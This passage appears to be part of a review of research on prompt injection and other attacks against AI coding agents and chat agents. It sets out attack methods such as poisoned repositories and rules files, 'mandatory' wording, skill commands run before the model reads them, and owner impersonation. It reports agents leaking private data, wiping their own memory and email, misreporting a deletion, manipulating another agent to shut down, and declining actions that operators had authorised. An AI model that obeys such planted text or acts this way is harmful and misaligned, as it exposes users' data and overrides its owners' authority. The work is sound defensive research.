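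The first column is also hard to compare with the others. In the role test, the user's instruction came after the system's and was next to the task, while in the social tests both instructions were in the same message. Some of the gap may therefore come from position rather than from weak role labels. Operators would learn more from a test in which a claim of authority in the user's message conflicted with a rule in the system message. Lena faces this conflict if the platform team has forbidden releases without tests, and these experiments don't show which instruction the assistant would follow.

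A follow-up study, *Who is In Charge?*, tried without success to give system instructions some of the influence that consensus has. It used steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's hidden states to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The vector was the difference between the model's activations in the consensus tests and in the system–user tests. Adding it made the model more likely to follow whichever instruction it already seemed to prefer, whether that instruction came from the system or the user. Vectors pointing in random directions also raised compliance.

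### An innocent request and a poisoned repository

Phrasing might also matter when the user isn't asking for anything improper. Suppose the date library's repository contains planted code that steals a file from any computer that runs it. Priya, who doesn't know this, might ask the assistant to install the library, run its tests or fix a bug in it, and she might word her request carefully or use only three words.

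Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, built a benchmark called CIPR to measure how much such choices matter. They took 20 public repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and planted file-stealing code in them. In some runs the code was in plain view in a file relevant to the task, and in others that file called a script hidden deeper in the repository. The team combined these two versions with four tasks, four phrasings of the request and three settings for the extra instructions loaded with it, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 with permission to take any action without asking.

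An attack succeeded if a mock server received the contents of the target file. Zhu and colleagues also recorded an alert whenever the agent explicitly identified the planted code as suspicious, warned about it or refused to run it. GPT-4o judged the alerts. In a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about six, but both counted 20 alerts in total.

| Task | Attack success (95% interval) | Alerts | Task completed | Completed without theft |
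|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Install and build | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

The abstract reports "up to a 4.5-fold" difference between tasks. The highest rate divided by the lowest is 5.3, and no other pair of these rates gives 4.5, so the figure is probably a mistake. Either way, the interval for running tests is far from those for the two repair tasks.

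Zhu and colleagues describe CIPR as a prompt-injection benchmark, but its attacks plant executable code rather than requests addressed to the model. When a user asks Codex to run the tests, the planted code runs too and carries out the theft, as it would if the user had typed the command. Runs without extra instructions show how little persuasion some of these attacks needed. In those that required Codex to run tests, it opened the poisoned file 72.3% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of the runs where it did. Those successes amount to 37.1% of all the test runs, but the overall theft rate was 44.7%, so in roughly one successful attack in six, Codex had not opened the poisoned file.

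When Codex did read the file, it raised an alert in 35.7% of cases during installation but in only 11.3% when running tests. Zhu and colleagues think that agents treat build configuration as something to inspect but test files as something to use. In one matched pair of runs on axios, a JavaScript networking library, Codex spotted a suspicious entry in the configuration during installation and warned the user. When asked to get the tests passing, it read the poisoned test file and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without warning the user.

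The planted code was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so this comparison can't separate the effect of what Priya asked for from the effect of where the code was hidden. The gap between running tests and fixing bugs doesn't have this problem, since both tasks involved test files. It probably reflects how often the agent had reason to run the file containing the planted code.

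### What the wording changed

To find realistic phrasings, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots posted on X and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. They kept 635, had a language model score them on twelve features such as vagueness and emotion, and grouped them into 15 styles. After a pilot experiment, they chose the three styles whose attack rates differed most from that of a plain request. One is chatty and vague ("hey can you check the test stuff"), one is terse and leaves most things unsaid, and one is full of typing errors. A language model then rewrote each request in each style without changing the task.

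| Phrasing | Attack success | Odds ratio against plain request (95% interval) | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.8% | – | 12.7% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 0.74 (0.54–1.01) | 11.9% |
| Terse | 20.5% | 0.71 (0.51–0.98) | 10.6% |
| Mistyped and vague | 26.5% | 1.04 (0.76–1.41) | 11.9% |

The odds ratios come from a regression that adjusts for the task and the extra instructions. A value of 0.71 means the odds of a successful attack were 29% lower with a terse request than with a plain one. Only the terse style's interval excludes 1, and only narrowly (p = 0.036). A test for any difference among the four phrasings gives p = 0.048.

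This evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because they don't adjust for how Zhu and colleagues picked these styles, which was for their extreme results in a pilot on part of the same benchmark. In the pilot, the terse, chatty and mistyped requests differed from the plain one by −10.6, −5.2 and +7.3 percentage points. In the full experiment, the differences were −5.3, −4.7 and +0.7. Results chosen for being extreme usually shrink when measured again, and the effect of typing errors almost vanished. The team also reports that mistyped requests tend to suppress alerts, but with Codex running GPT-5.5, alerts rose from 10.0% with the plain request to 15.0% with the mistyped one.

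People in a Slack channel tend to write chatty, vague requests, but there is no evidence here that this makes an attack more likely. The main experiment used three of the 15 styles and left out the emotional, urgent one, which is closer to how Lena writes.

### Why a terse request can look safer

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of terse phrasing in two incompatible ways. In one passage, they suggest that an agent given little information explores the project more thoroughly and so finds the poisoned file. Elsewhere, they argue that the agent does less and stops before the planted code runs.

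In the runs without extra instructions, the agent opened the poisoned file about as often after a terse request as after a plain one (82.5% against 83.9%), and alerts fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.6%. This is evidence against the explanation that the agent was discovering more, which should have raised both rates. A matched pair of runs on QMK, a keyboard firmware project, fits the other explanation. The plain request led to 52 tool calls and 6 test commands, one of which set off the planted code. The terse version, "Missing CLI for KLE conversion.", led to 37 tool calls and 2 test commands, and the agent finished without reaching the poisoned tests. It read the poisoned file in both runs without giving a warning.

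Attack success alone can't distinguish a careful agent from an idle one, because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0%. For that reason, Zhu and colleagues also report the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed. Subtracting that share from the overall completion and attack rates divides the runs into four outcomes:

| Phrasing | Completed, no theft | Completed, file stolen | Not completed, file stolen | Not completed, no theft |
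|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.5% | 19.8% | 6.0% | 31.7% |
| Chatty and vague | 41.5% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Terse | 40.5% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 39.0% |
| Mistyped and vague | 41.8% | 19.6% | 6.9% | 31.7% |

With terse requests, the share of runs that completed the task but let the file be stolen is 5.6 points lower than with plain requests. The share that completed it safely is also slightly lower. The share in the last column, where the agent neither completed the task nor let the file be stolen, is higher. Priya would lose fewer files by being terse, but she would also get less done. If she then asked the assistant to try again, the planted code would get another chance to run.

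The 8.6% attack rate for bug fixing is less reassuring than it looks because Codex completed fewer than half of those tasks. In 46.7% of runs, it didn't fix the bug and the attack failed. Bug fixing is still much safer than running tests when only completed tasks are counted, with the file stolen in about 7% of bug fixes and 49% of test runs.

Two of the paper's tables give different task completion rates for runs without extra instructions (64.3% and 36.8%), though their figures for attacks and alerts match. The breakdown above uses the set with the higher rate. Because the completion rates conflict, the breakdown is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

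### Security rules and other agents

Some runs had no extra instructions. Others had ordinary skills (instruction files for particular kinds of work) that the team collected from GitHub. The rest had those skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code or a requirement to ask before contacting the network.

Security rules raised the alert rate to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for skills alone and 10.5% for no extra instructions. Attack success hardly changed, at 22.6% without extra instructions, 25.5% with skills and 22.3% with skills and rules, and the intervals overlap. Zhu and colleagues say the alert often came too late to stop the code from running. They want the program around the model to halt the work as soon as the agent raises an alert.

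These averages conceal differences between tasks. Averaged over the four phrasings, attack success during installation fell from 29.6% without extra instructions to 18.8% with skills and rules. For bug fixing, it rose from 4.4% to 11.9%. Each rate comes from only about 160 runs, and selecting the largest changes after seeing the results exaggerates them. Still, security rules could plausibly help most when the agent inspects a file before running it. The added instructions also seem to have interfered with the work, since safe completion fell from 46.3% without them to 37.1% with skills and 41.2% with skills and rules.

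Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without extra instructions on other combinations of agent and model. The completion rates here come from the table with the lower figures.

| Agent and model | Attack success | Alerts | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

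The newer GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 in the same agent. Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, cut attack success by about two-thirds, so the program around the model evidently matters. But OpenCode also completed far fewer tasks, which may account for part of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues' claim that Claude Code is the most resistant of the four is hard to accept, because it was recorded as completing 0 tasks in 610 runs. Either the completion check was broken for this agent or something stopped the agent from working. If the agent wasn't working, its low attack rate is weak evidence of resistance.

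Running tests had the highest attack success rate in all four combinations, although in OpenCode it exceeded installation by less than one percentage point. The effect of terse requests was less consistent. It appeared again with GPT-5.5, where attacks succeeded in 19.4% of runs with terse requests and 25.6% with plain ones. With OpenCode, 10 attacks succeeded with terse requests and 12 with plain ones, out of 159 runs each. With Claude Code, 9 attacks succeeded with each type of request.

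Based on these results, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers rewrite every request into a standard, well-specified form before the agent sees it. Their figures give little reason to expect this to make the agent safer. Codex completed more work after the plain request than after any other phrasing, but attacks also succeeded more often after the plain request than after a chatty or terse one. Rewriting Priya's three-word message as a full specification would probably lead the agent to run more of the library's tests, including the poisoned one.

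## Controlled attacks on coding assistants through the files they read

Zhu and colleagues planted code in repositories, but an attacker can also plant sentences for the agent to read. Such sentences are harder to guard against in a repository than in an email, because an assistant can treat an email purely as information. If Priya's assistant treated the date library's repository that way, it couldn't install the library, because it would have to follow installation steps that a stranger wrote.

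Some files in a repository, such as AGENTS.md, exist only to give instructions. AGENTS.md stays in the agent's prompt for the whole session (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). When Priya asks for work on the library, she lets its publisher have some say in how to build and test it, but none in what leaves her computer. The file doesn't show where the publisher's authority ends. ASIDE requires someone to label each passage as instruction or data, and neither label is correct for such a file.

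Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the likely victim depends on who writes the text and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a project's README, the introductory page with the set-up steps, and visitors' agents read it, while the maintainers' own agents read issues, which anyone can write.

### Poisoned rules files

For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built AIShellJack, a system for testing what happens when a developer imports a poisoned rules file. They took five rules files from a popular public collection and paired each with a public project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. The projects were written in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript.

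The attacks were based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders use, and an open-source library of commands for testing defences against them. This gave 314 payloads covering 70 techniques. Each payload described an action in neutral technical language, without words like "steal", and a fixed template presented it as a required first step for debugging. The developer asked only for the code to be refactored according to the rules file. The editors had permission to run commands without asking.

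The team tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both from mid-2025. They ran Cursor's automatic mode, which selects the model, on all five projects, and four other combinations of editor and model on the TypeScript project only. This gave nine sets of 314 tests, or 2,826 in total. Each test was run once, with a three-minute limit.

To count successes, a program split the expected command and the commands that the editor ran into tokens, then calculated

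r = matched tokens / expected tokens

An attack succeeded if r was at least 0.2, or if any matched token belonged to something other than routine set-up (such as changing directory). One matching token can therefore be enough, but two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% correctly. The editor carried out the whole malicious action in 89.6% of the successful attacks, so the rates for complete attacks would be roughly a tenth lower than the published ones.

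In Cursor's automatic mode, attack success ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The table gives averages by the attacker's goal. Some payloads count under more than one goal.

| Goal | Payloads | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Get a first foothold | 3 | 93.3% |
| Survey the computer | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damage or disrupt it | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicate with the attacker's server | 17 | 80.0% |
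| Gather files | 20 | 77.0% |
| Run further code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gain higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Obtain passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoid detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Attempts to survey the computer may succeed so often because developers do much of the same surveying in their own work. For example, a command that lists environment variables contains little that would make a model refuse it. The low success rate for sending data out is less certain because it comes from nine payloads, and between two and seven of them succeeded, depending on the project.

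Results on the TypeScript project also varied by editor and model:

| Model | Cursor | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice | 83.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

(A breakdown of outcomes in the same paper gives 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor.) Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so neither model has a single rate that applies across editors. In 44.9% of tests with Gemini in Copilot, the editor ran only ordinary development commands. Liu and colleagues had no access to the editors' reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether the model had recognised the attack or just never acted on that part of the file.

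### What made the rules-file attack persuasive

The team also varied the wording, using 20 payloads in Cursor's automatic mode. Changing the developer's request made little difference, with between 15 and 19 attacks succeeding. Changing the attacker's wording mattered far more:

| Wording around the payload | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Compulsory first step, for debugging | 15 of 20 |
| Compulsory first step, no reason given | 17 of 20 |
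| For debugging, not marked compulsory | 0 of 20 |
| Minimal context | 1 of 20 |
| Original wording, elsewhere in the file | 19 of 20 |

The attacks worked because of the label "mandatory", and the debugging excuse seems to have added nothing. The often-quoted figure of 84% is therefore the success rate for one effective template, and the same payloads almost never worked without its key phrase. Attackers can also choose their wording, however, and Liu and colleagues did not try to optimise theirs.

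The developer's task hardly mattered here, but it changed the attack rate about fivefold in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The results probably differ because an editor reads its rules file whatever the task, while planted test code has to run before it can do harm.

Asking the developer to approve each terminal command would block only the most direct version of the attack. In another 314 tests on one of the Python projects, the team changed the template's instructions to have the editor write the malicious commands into a source file. The file contained malicious patterns in 88.2% of tests. A developer who later ran that program would also run those commands, without being asked to approve them.

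The team's follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeats the 2025 results for the same two product versions, so it isn't evidence that current versions are equally vulnerable. It also extends the argument from rules files to other material that developers import, citing a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 published skills.

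In a later study of similar files, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested whether malicious project files such as CLAUDE.md make agents write code that passes its tests but is insecure. They gave 36 tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode with two open models. The malicious files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, a difference of about two or three tasks, with no consistent pattern. Some agents identified the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

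A weak effect from one set of malicious files may be a poor guide to how well text refined by an attacker would work. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an automated search that keeps revising text in a rules file until agents add software packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. The paper reports that the attack has high success rates and substantially outperforms existing injection attacks.

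### README files

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from projects in five programming languages and added an instruction to send private data off the computer. They counted an attack as successful only if the data actually reached an outside server, a stricter standard than AIShellJack's. The main agent they tested was Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, and attacks on it succeeded up to 85% of the time. The team couldn't systematically test Cursor or Copilot.

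Direct commands, which gave the agent no choice, worked best, as similar wording had in the AIShellJack experiment. Appeals to the team or to company policy had intermediate success. The agent tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them.

The agent also complied more often when the action resembled ordinary computer work. It uploaded the file through an application in 6 of 7 attempts but emailed it to someone in only 1 of 7, although both actions send the file off the computer. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be careful about communication with people but not about equivalent operations on files.

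All 7 attempts succeeded when the upload instruction was one or two links away from the README, but only 3 did when it was four or five links away. The team recommends that agents follow documentation links only one level deep, which would still allow attacks from one link away, where every attempt succeeded.

Kao and colleagues also tried three other agents, and none completed the theft. OpenDevin found the right file and wrote the right copying command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. They call this a gap in capability rather than in security. An operator could reasonably object that sandboxes are meant to block such traffic.

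None of the 15 human participants, who came from a European university, identified an injected instruction as suspicious either. Each was asked to review three README files and improve their clarity, with no mention of security. The result suggests that a casual reader would miss such an attack, but it doesn't measure how well a security reviewer would do.

These experiments show what an attack can do, but they don't measure how often people try one. Nakibly and Babo searched the two million most-starred GitHub repositories for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found only four attacks in README files. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to human readers, so they would have missed the instructions that Kao and colleagues wrote in plain view.

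Nakibly and Babo also found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They replayed these attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked once they removed the hidden comments from the text. Real attackers may write less persuasive text than researchers do, or the models in the replay may be more resistant than those in earlier experiments. The replay doesn't show which explanation is correct.

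### Skills

Skills can contain scripts as well as written instructions. The agent's system prompt includes each skill's name and a short description, and the agent loads the full instructions when it judges them relevant. Users often install skills written by strangers.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill-Inject* that many defences don't apply to skill files. Looking for instructions in data doesn't help when the whole file is instructions and the defence has to find the bad ones. Some instructions can't be judged good or bad without more information. In one of their examples, a presentation skill tells the agent to back up every edited file to a server, which is sensible if the user's company runs the server but theft if a stranger does.

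The benchmark has 202 pairings of an injection with a task, run in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Without a policy to settle the ambiguous cases, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the injected instructions. These figures are hard to interpret as failure rates because obeying would have been right in some settings.

The team therefore added a policy to the system prompt that either prohibited the action or authorised it. Averaged over three models, a prohibition reduced the rate at which agents performed the action from 46.8% to 26.1%. Authorisation also lowered the rate slightly, to 43.1%, when it should have raised it, so the agents declined more than half of the actions that the operator had explicitly allowed. This suggests that some agents become more cautious at any mention of security, without working out what the policy permits. Other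 models became more willing when they had permission.

Other injections were harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. In single attempts, agents carried out 8.5% of these with Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, 46.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models, so robustness didn't simply increase with size. Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script, which agents often ran without reading, than when it was in the skill's text. The success rates were 62.8% and 53.7% respectively for obviously harmful actions, and 71.8% and 53.8% for ambiguous ones.

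Other researchers have reported much lower success rates for crude attacks. In *SkillJect* (2026), inserting openly malicious instructions into a skill never worked in Claude Code with any of four models. The attacks succeeded after an automated system hid the harmful part and repeatedly rewrote the skill in response to the agent's behaviour, though less often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with the other three models. The harmful instructions in *Skill-Inject* sound like routine guidelines, which probably explains why they worked without this refinement.

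A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that the same model weights that resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in a browser could fail against handwritten skills in a coding environment. The researchers wrote the skills, and the command line returned scripted output, so the result does not measure how common such skills are.

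### Commands that run before the model reads anything

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a skill attack that, unlike the previous ones, gives the model no chance to refuse. The researchers started with Clawsights, a published skill that claims to rank Claude Code users. It collects the user's GitHub access token, which may give access to private repositories, and sends it to the skill's website. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server and ran the skill in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified the theft and refused this initial version.

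They then moved the theft into dynamic context, a feature that lets a skill include fresh information such as a list of open pull requests. When someone uses the skill, Claude Code runs the commands marked in its file and replaces each one with its output before sending the finished text to the model. In the test, Opus generated a refusal to execute the skill, but Claude Code had already run the commands that stole the token.

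Training the model differently could not have prevented this theft, because the program around it ran the commands. Strictly speaking, the theft isn't prompt injection, since no model followed an instruction. The remedy is a setting in the program that lets an administrator turn off these commands for skills from users, projects and plugins. The setting matters even to people who never install skills, because Claude Code also loads skills from a repository once the user has chosen to trust it. Some flaws, since patched, bypassed that step. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes one in which a repository's configuration ran commands before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the repository.

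Datadog Security Labs later gave Claude Opus 4.7 a version of the skill without the dynamic commands, and Claude Code ran it without identifying the theft. Datadog says this happened consistently but doesn't say how many times it tried, and it sells a product that detects malicious skills. Even so, a refusal by one version of a model doesn't guarantee that the next version will refuse.

### The Maloyan and Namiot review

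Readers who want one number for all of this often quote the review by Maloyan and Namiot, whose abstract puts attack success against current defences above 85%. The review is more useful as a map of possible attacks. It classifies them in three ways:

| Dimension | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Typed by the user; placed in outside material; sent through the protocol that connects tools |
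| Form | Plain text; the meaning of code or context; images, sound or video |
| Spread | Happens once; persists in settings or memory; copies itself to other repositories or agents |

The stranger's paragraph in the date library's issue is a one-time attack, written in plain text and placed in outside material. It would become persistent if the assistant saved the instruction to its memory. The scheme covers more than prompt injection, because some of the protocol attacks it includes intercept network traffic and don't need to mislead a model.

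Maloyan and Namiot searched four research databases, found 183 papers and kept 78. They took their success rates from those papers and ran no replications. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the list of contributions gives 31 and 12. They also write that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, without saying which platforms or how they tested them. The figure can't be a share of the platforms in their comparison, which rates only five.

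The review also misreports AIShellJack's results. According to the review, attacks succeeded most often at stealing data (84%) and least often at keeping access (41%). Those figures are the highest and lowest overall success rates for different combinations of editor, model and project. Stealing data had the lowest success rate of any goal, at 55.6%, and keeping access reached 62.7%.

The review uses the 85% figure in two ways. In the abstract, it is the success rate of adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to a defence. The table behind this claim lists rates from 78% to 93% for six detection systems. The average is 86%, but two are below 85%. In the conclusion, "85%+" is the share of attacks that compromise at least one major platform.

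The share of attack types that work on at least one product can be high even when every product resists most of them. Suppose researchers try 17 types of attack on three products, and each product is vulnerable to only five types, all of which the other two resist. Then 15 of the 17 types, or 88%, work on at least one product, although each product is vulnerable to only 29% of them. The 29% is also not the chance that a given attempt succeeds, because a type might count as working even if it succeeded only occasionally.

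The review credits the "at least one platform" figure to *MCPSecBench* (2025), which tested 17 types of attack on three platforms. Success rates varied widely by attack and platform. Four types always succeeded on every platform, including one that intercepts network traffic. Without added defences, another succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on one platform, 26.7% on another and never on the third. Priya can't learn from the 85% how likely her assistant is to obey the stranger's issue. For that she would need a test of the same product version and model, with the permissions she has given it.

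## Observation of agents working in live chat channels

Benchmarks fix the conversation in advance, but in a live channel people can try a different approach after a refusal, and an agent that keeps notes can carry an instruction from one conversation into the next. Two groups have published observations of agents in live channels. One put experimental, lightly restricted agents on Discord, and the other tested Claude Tag, Anthropic's commercial agent for Slack.

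### Six agents on Discord

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat channels, tools and memory. Four of them, including Ash, Flux and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and an unrestricted command line. It could also edit any file in its workspace, including the standing instructions that OpenClaw adds to the model's input on every turn. Those instructions named the agent's owner, but other people could also message the agent on Discord or by email.

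The team wanted to know whether certain failures could happen, and one successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible. The sixteen published cases don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose what to try, didn't document every failed attempt and could revise an attack until it worked. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

### Obeying people other than the owner

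The agents Doug and Mira belonged to a researcher called Andy. A colleague of his asked them to list directories, create and transfer files, and find a way to put an image on the web, often without giving a reason. They did most of what she asked. Her requests looked harmless, and neither the agents nor OpenClaw checked whether she was allowed to use Andy's machines. The agents did pay some attention to who was asking. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

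Ash disclosed much more in a longer conversation about some lost emails. The researcher rejected each solution that Ash suggested, then accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher said that time was running out and asked for a table of every email since the previous day, specifying the columns. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Because he had combined blame, urgency and a precise technical request, it is unclear which of them mattered, or whether Ash would have produced the table for anyone who asked. A simple software check could have limited the search to emails that the researcher had sent or received.

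Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. In another case, a researcher emailed Ash a fictional password and then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, asked her to confirm, and went ahead when she did. Ash lost access to its mail. It reported that the password was gone, but the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash's owner, Chris, had not agreed to any of this and had to reinstall the mail software.

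### Private data inside an ordinary request

Jarvis managed email for a fictional owner. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the owner's mailbox. Jarvis declined to send the Social Security number during the set-up, so the researchers sent it themselves. It also refused a direct request for the number.

A researcher who was not the owner then approached Jarvis with an invented project. He mentioned the owner by name, said his whole team would be writing to Jarvis, and claimed a deadline was close. He asked first for a list of recent emails and then for the text and a summary of each. Jarvis supplied all of it, including the Social Security number and bank account number in the emails. When he asked Jarvis to check for omissions, it expanded the list from six emails to eighteen, one of which contained a personal secret about somebody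 else.

Jarvis refused to share the sensitive item when the request named it, but shared it as part of a larger document. Shapira and colleagues criticise the lack of redaction. Redacting the email would have kept the numbers private, but the man might still have had no right to read the rest. Nothing in the set-up checked whether the owner had allowed him to read the mailbox.

### Guilt and pressure

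Ash had published a document that named six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained in the public channel, and Ash apologised and offered to remove the researcher's name. The researcher rejected that offer and each later one as inadequate. During the argument, Ash handed over the full document, deleted all the researchers' names, addresses and research descriptions from its memory files, and agreed to leave the server. It then told other users more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to ignore their messages and kept replying.

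Ash did hold to some limits. It refused to print its entire memory file and offered a record of the deletions instead. It first agreed to delete the whole file, then called the demand disproportionate and refused, even when the researcher made forgiveness conditional on the deletion.

The researcher could fairly ask Ash to remove one name, but had no authority over notes about other people or over whether Ash stayed on the server. Those decisions belonged to Chris, Ash's owner, but nothing in the set-up referred them to him. When he stepped in after more than an hour and told Ash that the server was its own, Ash agreed at once to stay. Ash gave Chris's instruction priority once he spoke, but had not waited to hear from him first.

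Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible, and that the pressure worked because Ash had actually done something wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by repeating the conversation with a false accusation or a calm request. The controlled experiments on social cues tested rank and consensus but not guilt.

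### A false name in a new channel

Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent user ID. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the false name. The model's input there did not include the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, apparently because of the name and the tone of the messages. Ash began preparing to shut down the system. At the researcher's request, it also wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name, and reassigned administrative access.

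Ash had used the ID successfully in the first channel because it could compare new messages with earlier ones, but it had nothing reliable to compare them with in the second. Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can check messages against that. But Ash could edit those instructions during a conversation, so an attacker might persuade it to change the ID first. It would be safer for the relay program to compare the IDs and block privileged requests itself.

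### An editable document that became standing instructions

Another researcher gained lasting influence over Ash by proposing that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. They put it in a GitHub Gist, a web document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher could then change Ash's rules without telling anyone.

The changes added holidays on which agents had to behave in special ways. One holiday required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and another allowed it to send professional emails without permission. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash followed the rules and sent Flux an email meant to manipulate it into shutting down. The researcher also added a table of banned members and their alleged offences. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including members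 of the research team. Ash also shared the link with other agents, which could have extended the attacker's influence to them.

This was an indirect injection in a file that worked much like AGENTS.md, except that Ash had helped to write it. Reviewing the document before Ash saved the link would not have been enough, because the harmful rules were added later. Someone with authority would have had to approve each change, or Ash would have had to keep a fixed copy.

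Shapira and colleagues think that presenting the orders as holidays made them seem less suspicious than explicit rules would have. They don't report a comparison, and the table of banned members worked without being presented as a holiday.

### The attempts that failed

One researcher tried to spread an injection to other agents by asking an agent to publish a fake system broadcast on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The broadcast contained encoded instructions for any agent reading it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning about data loss. The agent decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to steal data and refused to post them. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in a picture of a corkboard.

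The same researcher then typed fake configuration commands and tags that claimed administrator status. The agent treated them as ordinary text and refused more than 14 variations on the tags. Some of these attempts were jailbreaks, such as a request for instructions on hotwiring a car. The broadcast was also harmful on its face. In each case, the agent could refuse based on the request alone, without working out whether the sender had authority. In most of the successful attacks, the sender asked for something that an owner could properly request, such as a list of emails or the removal of a member.

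Fourteen refusals are also weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 14, this stays above 5% for any p up to about 19%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 consecutive refusals. Variations on a single idea aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

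Flattery also failed. A researcher challenged an agent to prove its skill by sending an email with a forged sender address, and it refused even after she explained that the exercise would harm no one.

After disclosing the emails, Jarvis repeatedly refused to alter one. The researcher said that a bank account number was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis could edit the mail server's files directly, because Jarvis and the server shared storage. Jarvis said it would use only the normal mail interface. Perhaps reading out emails looked to Jarvis like routine office work, while bypassing the interface looked like hacking. Kao and colleagues similarly found that their agent uploaded files more readily than it emailed them.

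In the main test of social engineering, a researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from his own email address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Neither agent believed him. They sought confirmation through Andy's Discord account, received it, and congratulated each other on Discord. Shapira and colleagues call this verification circular, since an impostor who controlled the account would have given the same answer. They are right, but an unfamiliar email address was even weaker evidence, and the agents had no independent way to reach Andy. An owner who really had lost his accounts would have been locked out unless he had already set up a recovery method.

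When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed the requests on Discord, where Doug warned that they fitted a pattern of probing. Mira asked Andy for guidance and said it would stop complying.

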